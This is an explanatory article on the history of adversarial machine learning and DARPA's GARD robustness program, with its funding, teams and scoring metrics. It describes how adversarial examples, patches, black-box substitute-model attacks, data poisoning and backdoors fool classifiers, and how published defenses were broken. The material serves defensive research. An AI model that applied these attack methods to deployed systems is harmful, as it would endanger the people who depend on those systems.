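# Military and Intelligence Funding of Adversarial Machine Learning and DARPA's GARD Program

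## Attacks on machine learning and the agencies that pay for defenses

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to deliberately make a machine-learning system fail, and how to prevent it. The field developed around spam filters in the 2000s and turned to image recognition in the 2010s. From 2019, US defense and intelligence agencies funded it through large research programs. The best known is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), run from 2019 to 2024 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research.

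Concern about attacks on machine learning predates deep learning. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data does not react to the person mining it. They listed spam, fraud and network intrusion as areas where the data does react, along with surveillance and counter-terrorism.

### How many tiny changes flip a decision

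An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which uses only multiplication and addition.

Take a picture of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results; a total above zero means "tank" and a total below zero means "truck". Suppose every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a certain picture of a tank scores +0.5. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is nothing. But there are 1,000 of them, all pulling the same way, so the total drops by 1.0 and the score goes from +0.5 to −0.5. The classifier now answers "truck". (Random changes of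 the same size would mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.03.)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a general formula for how small changes to many inputs add up. If each of n inputs moves by ε and the average weight has size m, the classifier's score can move by up to ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when each pixel changes only slightly. For a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could move by 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people.

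A deep neural network has no single weight per pixel, so an attacker instead computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction in which a small change raises the model's error fastest. The "fast gradient sign method" moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that counts against this explanation. Images and their attacked copies did not lie on the same linear piece of the network, and the network bent more in the direction of the attack than in a random one. The attack works on both kinds of model, but the arithmetic above is exact for the linear classifier and at best a partial account of the deep network.

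### Patches, poison and what the attacker knows

An attacker outside a camera system cannot adjust every pixel but can put something in front of the camera. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that makes a vision model miss or misidentify objects in the camera's view. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA's announcement of GARD, includes a common example, a stop sign altered so that a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

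Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular sticker in the corner of an image. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

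Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, they can only send queries and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, they have neither kind of access, so they develop the attack on their own substitute model and hope it also misleads the target.

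*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can fool a model by querying it and training a substitute. The researchers started with about a hundred images of digits, used the target model to label them, and trained the substitute on those labels. They repeatedly expanded the training set with new images, generated along the directions in which the substitute's output changed fastest and labeled by the target. They then used the gradient method to create attack images against the substitute and sent them to the target. After 800 queries, a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of the attack images and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%. The researchers had trained both models themselves through the companies' public services. The substitute doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. In *Transferability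 in Machine Learning* (2016), deep networks and logistic regression both worked as substitutes for every technique studied except decision trees. Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection, which matters to agencies whose models are mostly secret.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a completed defense works and designs the attack to defeat it.

### Adversarial training

The most durable defense of the period is also the most obvious one. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an early version, which cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a precise objective. For a training set of N examples it reads:

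$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{d_i \in S}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i + d_i),\ y_i\big)$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ its correct label, f the model, w the model's parameters and ℓ the loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks, for each example, the change dᵢ from a permitted set S that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer looks for the parameters that make the average of those worst-case losses as small as possible. In practice, the inner part is handled with a repeated version of the gradient method, which takes a small step, moves the result back into S if it has left, and steps again. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered examples.

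Under the strongest attacks tested, the resulting networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small color photographs.

Mądry and colleagues defined S as a limit on how much any single pixel may change, and a low loss under the formula guarantees robustness only to changes within that limit. Papernot and colleagues had already tested a model against changes slightly larger than those it was trained on. Trained against changes of 0.3 per pixel, the model was fooled by 0.91% of direct attacks of that size and 29.56% of attacks of size 0.4. The kind of change matters as much as the size. A patch changes a few pixels by a lot, so it falls outside S, and the training does not prepare the model for it. Nobody can define an S that covers everything an enemy might do with paint, cloth and a printer.

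A second gap is that the promise holds only if the inner step finds the worst change, and nobody can be sure that it does for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points and kept arriving at similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though the similar losses were good evidence rather than proof.

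### Published, then broken

Most other defenses of those years fared worse. The best-documented case is defensive distillation, which Papernot's group proposed in November 2015 in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The method trains one network, uses its output probabilities as the labels for a second network of the same shape, and divides the raw scores by a large constant, the "temperature", during training. On handwritten digits, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45%. The group wrote that the method would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of it.

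Eight months later, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) exploited this. Distillation resets the temperature to 1 at test time, which leaves the network's raw scores far larger than normal. The probabilities are then so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, leaving an attack that follows the gradient with no direction to move in. Scaling the scores back down, along with two other small changes, brought the attack to 96.4% success. A fuller paper that August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), reached 100% with three new attacks. It also found that raising the temperature had no effect on how large a change the attacker needed, so distillation had hidden the gradient without fixing the weakness.

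In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine defenses accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out those with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven, which re-encodes each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, had reached 80% accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training. Their attack reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, held up to their stated claims. The researchers added that adversarial training against attacks that limit the change to each pixel gives only limited protection against attacks constrained by a different measure of distance.

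In its solicitation for proposals, quoted in Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019), DARPA described researchers as "increasingly pessimistic" and suspected that defenses were harder to build than attacks.

### The agencies and how they buy research

DARPA pays outside teams to do most of its research. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies, and its TrojAI program funds research on detecting backdoors. The armed services have their own research bodies, including the Army Research Laboratory and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which employ scientists and fund universities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has its own laboratory for cybersecurity research.

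A DARPA or IARPA program usually starts with one program manager who has a problem to solve. The agency invites interested teams to a "proposers day" and publishes a solicitation, often called a Broad Agency Announcement. The solicitation splits the work into technical areas, such as theory and testing, and teams bid for the areas that suit them. The winners, called performers, work under contract in phases of a year or two. At the end of each phase, the agency can make the task harder or drop a team. An independent evaluator, which has no defense of its own in the program, tests everyone's work on the same data by the same measures. Independent testing mattered because, from 2015 to 2018, inventors had repeatedly proved to be poor testers of their own defenses.

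The service laboratories often buy research more loosely, by funding a consortium for years at a time. In March 2013 the U.S. Army Research Laboratory (2013) invited proposals for a Cyber Security Collaborative Research Alliance. It asked for short white papers by late April and full proposals by July, and planned to choose a winner at the end of September. Penn State won the award, worth $23.2 million over five years and up to $48.2 million over ten.

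Military funding of research on adversarial examples began with this alliance, some years before GARD. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), an early attack paper, acknowledged the Army Research Laboratory as sponsor under the alliance's agreement. Its attack succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 4% of an image's pixels. McDaniel led the alliance at Penn State, and another co-author, Ananthram Swami, worked at the Army laboratory and managed the alliance for it. The same agreement supported defensive distillation, the black-box attack on the Amazon and Google models, and a follow-up, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). Carlini and Wagner's August 2016 paper, which defeated defensive distillation, also had military support. It listed an Air Force Office of Scientific Research award among its funding sources, along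 with Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco and the Hewlett Foundation.

Most likely, one university group took up attacks on machine learning under a general cybersecurity grant, not as part of a plan, and the agencies made the subject a program of its own only once it looked urgent. The Army set up the alliance to protect its networks from cyberattack. The alliance's mission statement in the U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) covers network vulnerabilities, the detection of malicious activity and "agile cyber maneuver", but not attacks on machine learning. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) lists planned funding of a modest $3.0 million to $4.2 million a year for the alliance from 2014 to 2018, to support work at several universities on many subjects. Other central papers had no military sponsor. Goodfellow and colleagues worked at Google,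 and Athalye and colleagues credited the National Science Foundation, Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation.

### What officials feared

By 2020 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had an Adversarial AI Working Group. In a short paper, *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020), its members from Army research centers, the NSA's laboratory and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center warned that attacks could cause "catastrophic failures for missions" that depend on machine learning. The paper did not represent official policy.

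The group complained that researchers were defending the model and neglecting the rest of the pipeline, from data collection to deployment, where poisoned data can do damage that carries through every later stage. It said defenses that worked on images and spam had "limited success" in protecting computer networks, which is a large part of what these agencies do. It was especially interested in transfer attacks because government models are often not public. It also described "boiling frog" attacks on systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like. In these, the attacker makes the traffic slightly stranger each day, never enough to set off an alarm, until the system accepts malicious activity as normal. The group also doubted that an average success rate is always the right measure of risk, since a single rare failure might matter more.

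Shipp and colleagues based their case on laboratory results and on the expectation that the armed forces would soon depend on machine learning models. They cited no enemy attack on a fielded military system. They also wrote that methods for evaluating a model's security had not received enough study. GARD was supposed to help fill that gap, and they named it and TrojAI as leading the way.

In nearly all of their examples, the danger comes from an outsider. This is the security framing, in which robustness means protecting a trusted model from an outside attacker who controls its inputs or training data. In the alignment framing, the main risk is a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, whether or not anyone attacks it.

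## What GARD asked researchers to do

DARPA wrote the security framing into the terms of GARD's contracts. The program's solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, published on February 12, 2019, asked for defenses against "deception attacks", which manipulate a machine-learning system's inputs to make it behave incorrectly. People who work on AI alignment mostly use "deception" for a model that misleads its developers or users, but in GARD the term refers only to a person deceiving a model. The program did not cover models that misled their operators when nobody had tampered with their inputs or training data.

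### An arms race that attackers were winning

DARPA described the series of defenses that were published and then broken as an arms race, in which attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target. The agency blamed much of the problem on the lack of a general theory of why learned models were vulnerable. Without one, defenders reacted to attacks one at a time, and a defense against one attack usually did little against the next. DARPA also complained that researchers measured robustness in simple ways that had little bearing on security.

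DARPA praised one existing defense, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but objected that it was slow and protected only against the kind of input change it was designed for. DARPA wanted defenses that hold against whole classes of attack, and it said in advance that it would not fund work aimed only at specific attacks.

In the program announcement, the agency also mentioned recent theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep networks are inevitable. This was at odds with the word "Guaranteeing" in the program's name, so DARPA made the guarantees conditional. It asked for algorithms with performance bounds that depend explicitly on the threat and on the resources of both sides. For example, accuracy might be guaranteed to stay above 80% as long as the attacker changes no pixel by more than a certain amount and has only an hour of computing time, with no guarantee if the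 attacker has a week.

GARD had three objectives: a theory of defensible AI, general defense algorithms, and a way to test which defense works best in a given situation with the resources available. DARPA hoped biology would offer some help. Hava Siegelmann, the program manager who launched GARD, compared the defenses DARPA wanted to an immune system, which defeats an attack and remembers it for next time. Under the solicitation, biological methods were welcome, but they would get credit only for defending AI systems, not for closely resembling biology.

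### Defenders, testers and an examiner

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. The first, on defenses, had a theoretical half and a practical half. Theory teams had to make progress in each phase on at least one of four problems:

- how to measure robustness that carries over to new data
- what makes a system vulnerable or robust
- which situations and algorithms anyone can defend at all
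- what a defense costs relative to the threat

They had to publish papers, but they did not have to run their ideas on the program's test software.

DARPA called the practical half "the heart of the GARD program". Every team working on it had to defend models for still images and models for audio, video or both. A team could specialize in defending against data poisoning or against attacks on a finished model. It had to state which scenarios its algorithm could handle and where the algorithm failed. This requirement was useful because researchers who proposed defenses had tended to leave it to others to find the weaknesses.

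The second technical area was evaluation. DARPA planned to pick one team to build a testbed, which is software for running many attacks against many defenses under the same conditions. The team would also program the published attacks and the standard defenses used for comparison. No organization could win work in both technical areas, so the teams building new defenses would not also build the testbed. A government evaluator, not recruited through this solicitation, would design the test scenarios and run the tests. DARPA said it separated these roles to avoid conflicts of interest, a common concern in contracting.

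Teams would have "ample notice" of each test scenario and could join the discussion of what the scenarios should be. An enemy would give less warning, and a team that knows the test can tune its defense to it. But DARPA wanted to learn why defenses work, and a team that has never seen a kind of data may fail for reasons unrelated to the attack.

The whole program was to last 48 months, in three phases, with evaluations twice a year.

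| Phase | Length | Sensors | What the tests introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One camera or one audio source | Large image collections; identifying speakers from a set of 20 with the same accent and language; finding and identifying objects in video |
| 2 | 18 months | Several cameras or audio sources | Prediction tasks; black-box attacks; combinations of attacks; backdoors |
| 3 | 18 months | Mixed sensors, such as video with sound | White-box attacks; defenses that adapt or gather more data |

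"Adaptive" in the third phase describes the defense, not the attack. DARPA had noticed that existing defenses were fixed, and wanted ones that could adjust as the attack changed or direct their own sensors. For example, a camera system that classified a road sign with low confidence might take another image from a different angle.

The table also shows that attackers were to know more in later phases, with white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, listed only for the last. Academic researchers had exposed most of the weak defenses of previous years by starting with white-box attacks. A defense that did well early in GARD might therefore have passed only the easier test. The order may have been less strict than the table suggests, since DARPA also promised scenarios with a range of attacker knowledge. The targets rose steeply. For images, the share of lost accuracy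 that a defense had to recover rose from more than 30% in the first phase to more than 95% in the last.

### What the program covered

Most research at the time dealt with attacks on digital images, where the attacker can change each pixel directly. DARPA considered physical attacks, such as stickers on a street sign, to be of "prime importance to real systems" and required at least one physical test in every phase. GARD also covered poisoned training data, backdoors that result from poisoning, and all three levels of attacker knowledge, including transfer attacks, which DARPA called "blind".

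Teams had to protect systems that identify objects in pictures, systems that locate them, and, in later phases, systems that predict what comes next. They also had to report how much computing time their defenses used, because some systems need protection in real time and others can tolerate a delay. DARPA objected that published attacks often assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power, and it wanted tests that set limits for both attackers and defenders.

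GARD focused on images, audio and video. From the second phase, the images could include infrared or depth readings as well as ordinary color. Text was optional, as were infrared, laser ranging and experimental vision chips. This focus was natural in early 2019, when the best-known attacks were on vision models, but it gave language models only a minor place in the program shortly before they became the field's main subject.

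### What it left out

The solicitation has a page of exclusions, some of which simply keep the program to a manageable size. It excluded data theft and privacy attacks, including "model inversion", in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model, because those attacks do not make the model behave incorrectly. It also excluded general cybersecurity because GARD concerned weaknesses that come from machine learning itself. An intruder who steals a password and replaces a model's output, for example, has not exploited a weakness in the model. DARPA also declined to fund methods that only detect attacks. Detection could be part of a defense, but a car that detects an attack still has to identify the sign in front of it.

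Ordinary noise was out as well, and the 1,000-pixel picture of a tank from the previous section shows why. If each pixel moves by 0.01 up or down at random, and not in the direction an attacker would choose, the chance that the answer changes to "truck" is below 1 in 10⁵⁴. Random testing would never come across the harmful picture, yet an attacker can produce it every time. A model can therefore cope very well with noise and have no protection against an attacker. (The exclusion does not fit well with the solicitation's own introduction, in which DARPA also promised robustness to "the perturbations encountered in real-world operation".)

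DARPA also excluded game theory, AI strategy and "agent models". It considered these broad problems that belonged in other programs, though a team could borrow a method from them if it helped against deception attacks. Teams could also propose ways to defend systems that learn by trial and error or act with "substantial levels of autonomy", but GARD did not cover research on whether such systems might themselves pursue the wrong aims.

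GARD's most questionable rule barred funded researchers from developing new attacks to advance their work. DARPA wanted defenses tested only against published attacks. It gave no reason, but it probably wanted the money to go to defense, and it may not have wanted to pay for new ways to break widely used software.

The broken defenses of 2016 to 2018 had mostly survived the published attacks. They failed when someone designed an attack for that particular defense, and such an attack on a new defense is, almost by definition, unpublished. The testing team could adapt published attacks to a scenario, for example by moving them into the physical world, but the solicitation does not mention adapting them to the defense under test. On a strict reading, a GARD defense could pass because nobody in the program had permission to design the attack that would break it. The risk was smaller because researchers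 outside the program could still attack whatever GARD's teams published, and the testing team had to add new attacks from the literature as they appeared.

The rule also conflicted with the program's plans for audio. DARPA wanted physical attacks tested and invited teams to work on audio, but it said the literature contained no physical audio attacks, so someone had to invent one before anyone could defend against it. DARPA seems to have anticipated the problem, because the solicitation provides for renegotiating a team's work if the published attacks prove insufficient.

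### Military reasons, civilian data

GARD excluded military systems and military datasets, and this exclusion affects how to read its results more than any other. DARPA described GARD as a basic research program that would study machine learning under general assumptions about attackers. The test scenarios would not imitate any specific military system, and the program would not focus on sensors unique to the Defense Department.

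Announcements and news reports gave a different impression of the program. At the launch, DARPA used the example of the altered stop sign, with a self-driving car accelerating through the junction. Siegelmann warned of the "chaos that could ensue in the near future" once attack methods matured, and spoke of machine learning entering critical infrastructure. These are civilian dangers, though road safety is not DARPA's job. DARPA gave the military reason in the budget justification that the Pentagon sent to Congress a month later, in March 2019. It called the techniques essential if the department is to rely on machine learning in "contested environments", where an enemy is trying to interfere. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries* later went further, presenting GARD as help for advanced targeting systems, which an enemy might trick into taking a friendly vehicle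 for a hostile one.

The case for GARD rested on cars that could crash and weapons that could be fooled, but the contracts didn't ask researchers to make either safer. There are good arguments for this arrangement. A secret program would have excluded most of the people who knew how to break defenses. Using civilian data let universities and companies take part without security clearances, and DARPA expected to place no restrictions on what they published. Foreign organizations could also apply. Participants had to hand over their source code, and the testbed had to be usable by other organizations.

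There is also a scientific argument that if the weakness comes from how models learn, it hardly matters whether the pictures show street signs or armored vehicles. DARPA took roughly this view when it wrote that the scenarios would focus on the essential factors behind the robustness of real systems.

This argument is stronger for failures than for successes. A defense that fails on ordinary photographs will probably fail on military images too, since an attack is no harder to compute for a picture of a tank. But a defense that succeeds on photographs may depend on features that radar images don't share, such as color or the usual size of objects. Someone would have to repeat the tests on military data before an officer could rely on the result, and the solicitation left that work to whoever took over the tools at the end.

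### The teams and the money

DARPA invited short abstracts by February 26, 2019, and full proposals by April 11, and told applicants to assume a December 1 start. It was some months after that before the winners were announced. Intel (2020) reported in April that it would be the prime contractor, leading a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, in a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. The team began with object detection and tried to protect it using what Intel called spatial, temporal and semantic coherence. Intel did not explain the method, but the general idea is that a real object fits its surroundings. A stop sign that appears in one video frame and vanishes in the next, or that hangs in the middle of a lake, is suspicious. Intel's press release also acknowledged that adversarial attacks are "rare".

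The University of Maryland won $3.1 million over four years, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an announcement from its computing institute, UMIACS. Tom Goldstein led the team of six professors, which planned to study both poisoning and attacks on finished models. The team wanted to prove mathematically that some defenses would stop certain attacks. This goal is closer to the "guaranteeing" in the program's name than anything in Intel's plan. The team also planned to study copyright detection and stock-market bots, whose security nobody had examined, as far as Goldstein knew. These are not military applications, but the solicitation allowed them.

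DARPA's program page, *GARD*, credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the program's tools and data. With Intel, Georgia Tech and Maryland, that makes eight organizations, a mixture of defense contractors, technology companies and universities. IBM and Google also had commercial reasons to care about the subject.

In its budget justification, DARPA listed $6.1 million for GARD as a whole in fiscal year 2019, which ended that September, and requested $17.2 million for 2020. The 2019 money was for identifying the causes of vulnerability and developing ways to measure robustness. The increase was for defenses and the first version of the testbed.

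Both sums came from DARPA's account for basic research, in the part for mathematics and computer science. GARD's share of that part was to rise from about 3% in 2019 to about 8% in 2020. Its 2020 request was slightly larger than the $16.8 million for Machine Common Sense, a program on everyday reasoning by computers, and well below the $27.0 million for a group of social-science projects. GARD was a respectable but normal size for a DARPA program. It had grown out of problems met in Lifelong Learning Machines, an earlier DARPA program, and may have changed its name, since one sentence of its budget entry still uses the name "RAIAD".

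For 2021 to 2024, the same document projects spending of $213.6 million to $236.7 million a year on mathematics and computer science as a whole, but does not list GARD separately. If DARPA had spent at the requested 2020 rate for four years, the program would have cost about $75 million, including the money for 2019. This is a rough guess because it rests on two figures, one of them only a request, and DARPA programs rarely spend evenly. Maryland's award would be about 4% of that total, leaving room for many teams of that size, or for a few large contracts and a handful of university grants.

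### Three managers and a misdated launch

Siegelmann was the technical contact in the 2019 solicitation. Bruce Draper was the project lead by May 2022, according to *GARD* (2022) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) quotes Alvaro Velasquez speaking for the program. The person who wrote GARD's goals was therefore no longer in charge when it delivered its results, which is routine at DARPA because managers usually serve for only a few years.

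ClearanceJobs also gives the wrong starting date, stating that DARPA announced GARD in January 2022. Hunter (2022), in *DARPA Releases GARD Program to Help Strengthen AI Against Attacks*, called it a new program in a January 19 post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, likewise reported a launch. The Debrief described GARD as "recently unveiled" in an article that quotes a DARPA official's remarks from March 2024, when the program was nearly over.

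The confusion very likely began with a press release. On December 21, 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that it was making GARD's testbed, datasets and other tools public, and several writers mistook this release for the start of the program. Draper, who was running GARD by then, defended the openness by citing cryptography, where he said people had found that the technology improves "if you are open to letting people take a run at things", as quoted by MeriTalk.

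The earlier documents make the date clear. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) reported the plans in January 2019, and DARPA met prospective applicants on February 6 and issued the solicitation six days later. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) said, vaguely but correctly, that GARD "kicked off a few years ago". The error matters for judging the program. DARPA planned for four years of work and published the tools nearly three years after it first asked for them, whereas a 2022 start would mean that the tools appeared at once and the defenses within about two years.

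## How GARD scored a defense

DARPA fixed its scoring rules before it had hired anyone. The solicitation defines two main scores, the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD). Both come from four measurements of accuracy, the share of inputs that a system gets right:

- N: no attack, no defense
- P: attack, no defense
- B: attack, with a standard defense
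- M: attack, with the new defense

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad\text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. A score of 1 means it recovers all of it, 0 means it recovers none, and a negative score means it lowers accuracy further. DIBD divides the new defense's gain by the standard defense's gain, so a score above 1 means the new defense improves on the standard one. DARPA called this "the ultimate goal of defenses".

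Suppose a model labels 90% of images correctly, and an attack cuts that to 10%. A standard defense raises accuracy to 40%, and a new one raises it to 50%. The new defense recovers 40 of the 80 percentage points lost, so its DFOM is 0.5. The standard defense recovers 30, so the new defense's DIBD is 40/30, or 1.33.

DARPA wanted both scores because some scenarios are harder to defend than others. A DFOM of 0.5 might be poor in an easy scenario but excellent in a hard one. DARPA considered DIBD better for comparing results across scenarios because the standard defense faces the same difficulty as the new one. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for control systems, also uses the DFOM formula, under the name "defense recovery".

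### What the targets imply

DARPA set the same DFOM targets for every kind of input. After the first phase, its DIBD targets were much higher for sound and video than for images. A defense had to exceed these figures:

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The defense in the example passes Phase 1, though only just on DIBD, and fails Phase 2 on both scores. (DARPA wrote that it expressed the goals in "DFOM or DIBD", which leaves some doubt about whether a team had to meet both.)

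The two scores are related through r, the share of the lost accuracy that the standard defense recovers, which is (B−P)/(N−P). DIBD equals DFOM divided by r. A defended model under attack normally does no better than an undefended model that is not under attack, so M is normally at most N, DFOM at most 1, and DIBD at most 1/r.

A DIBD above 3 is therefore possible only if the standard defense recovers less than a third of the loss. It must recover less than 10% for a DIBD above 10, and less than 1% for a DIBD above 100. In the example, r is 30/80, or 0.375, so even a perfect defense would score 2.67 and miss the final image target.

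This makes DIBD an odd measure to set a target for. In the last phase for images, if the standard defense recovers less than 31.7% of the loss, every defense that meets the DFOM target also meets the DIBD target. If the standard defense recovers more than 33.3%, no defense can meet the DIBD target. Once a defense has met the DFOM target, its own quality affects whether it also meets the DIBD target only when the standard defense falls between those two figures.

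DARPA didn't explain the ratio of 100. It probably expected the existing defenses for sound and video to be close to useless, since there were so few of them, and a large ratio is easy to reach when the denominator is tiny.

### Dividing by almost nothing

*Scenarios*, part of the documentation for GARD's testbed, Armory, lists N, P and B for several tests. In one, a model classifies overhead images of places, and an attacker adds the same faint pattern to every image. N is 93%, P is 6% and B is 40%, so the best possible DIBD is 87/34, or 2.56. A defense could therefore meet the Phase 2 target on this test, but no defense could meet the Phase 3 target.

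When the same test used a patch instead of the faint pattern, accuracy was 21% with the standard defense (B) and 23% with no defense (P). This makes the denominator of DIBD negative, so better defenses get lower scores. A perfect defense gets −35, while one that lowers accuracy to 20% gets +1.5, which beats the Phase 1 target. In another test, which combined radar and optical images, both P and B were zero, so DIBD is undefined.

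For video, Armory gives results for 15 attack settings, each on 100 clips. Undefended accuracy without an attack was 92%. The smallest gain a standard defense can show is one clip, or one percentage point, so the highest possible DIBD is about 92. No defense could reach the target of 100 in any setting, and the Phase 2 target of 10 was possible in only four. A larger test set would allow finer measurements, but a ratio that depends on one or two clips would still be mostly due to chance.

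The choice of standard defense matters just as much. DARPA had suggested Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training as an example, but for most image tests Armory's baseline was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in the picture and may remove some of the attack with it. JPEG compression is much easier to beat than adversarial training, so a DIBD of 2 against one is not comparable with a DIBD of 2 against the other. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret the score.

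These problems may be why the scores didn't feature much in the testbed. Armory's *Measurement Overview* lists dozens of built-in measures, including accuracy and the size of the attacker's change, but not DFOM or DIBD. Anyone who has the four accuracies can easily calculate both scores, and the accuracies are more informative.

### An attack that ignores the defense

DARPA recognized that teams could game some metrics. It also defined N−M, the accuracy still lost with the defense in place, and warned that a weak attack could make this figure look good. If an attack only reduces accuracy from 90% to 85%, a defense that does nothing leaves a gap of 5 points. DFOM avoids this problem because a defense that does nothing scores zero, however weak the attack is.

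But DFOM has a similar, more serious weakness. P comes from attacking the undefended model, and M from attacking the defended one. An attack can work well against the undefended model and still fail against the defended one for a trivial reason, such as a hidden gradient, that a competent attacker would get around. Suppose N is still 90% and P is still 10%, and the defense holds accuracy at 80% against an attack that wasn't designed to beat it. Its DFOM is 0.875, well above the Phase 2 target. If an adaptive attack then cuts accuracy to 20% against the same defense, DFOM drops to 0.125, which fails even Phase 1.

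Drops of this size are common. One defense had a claimed accuracy of 72% on the small photographs of CIFAR10, based partly on tests with a good standard attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that an adaptive attack cut its accuracy to 11%.

Six days after DARPA issued the solicitation, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that testing against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility". They reasoned that every existing attack had been developed and tuned on existing defenses, so there was a good chance it would work badly on a new one. They wanted evaluators to ask why a defense stops the known attacks and then build an attack that it doesn't stop. GARD's rule against developing new attacks fits poorly with this advice, but the testbed's designers seem to have agreed with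 it, because Armory lists adaptive attacks for most of its scenarios.

An evaluator can also test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a method that slightly modifies a model so that each input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then checks whether the attack finds it. An attack that misses these examples is too weak to support any claim about a defense. The researchers applied the test to 13 published defenses that had already been broken, and it would have flagged the original evaluation as inadequate in 11 cases. A DFOM would be much stronger evidence if accompanied by a result like this.

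### Samples, costs and kinds of error

Scores vary with the images in the test, so DARPA asked for a histogram of results over many random samples. It required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of those results for a given attack. This could mean that nine in ten samples must reach the target, or that only the best tenth must.

The difference can decide whether a team passes. Suppose a defense has an average DFOM of 0.65 and the samples follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top tenth of its samples score above 0.71, so it would meet the Phase 2 target of 0.7 under the looser reading. It would fail under the strict reading, because the score that nine-tenths of its samples exceed is only 0.59. The strict reading makes more sense, since the rule was meant to keep a team from passing because of a lucky sample. Under either reading, the percentile accounts for variation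 between samples of inputs, not for whether a different attack would do better.

DARPA also planned to consider several secondary measures:

- how much access, and how many queries or poisoned samples, the attack needed
- the computing time and effort to train the defense and to run it
- energy use, which matters for a system that runs on a battery
- false alarms, misses, and success in recovering from a targeted attack, meaning one that aims for a particular wrong answer

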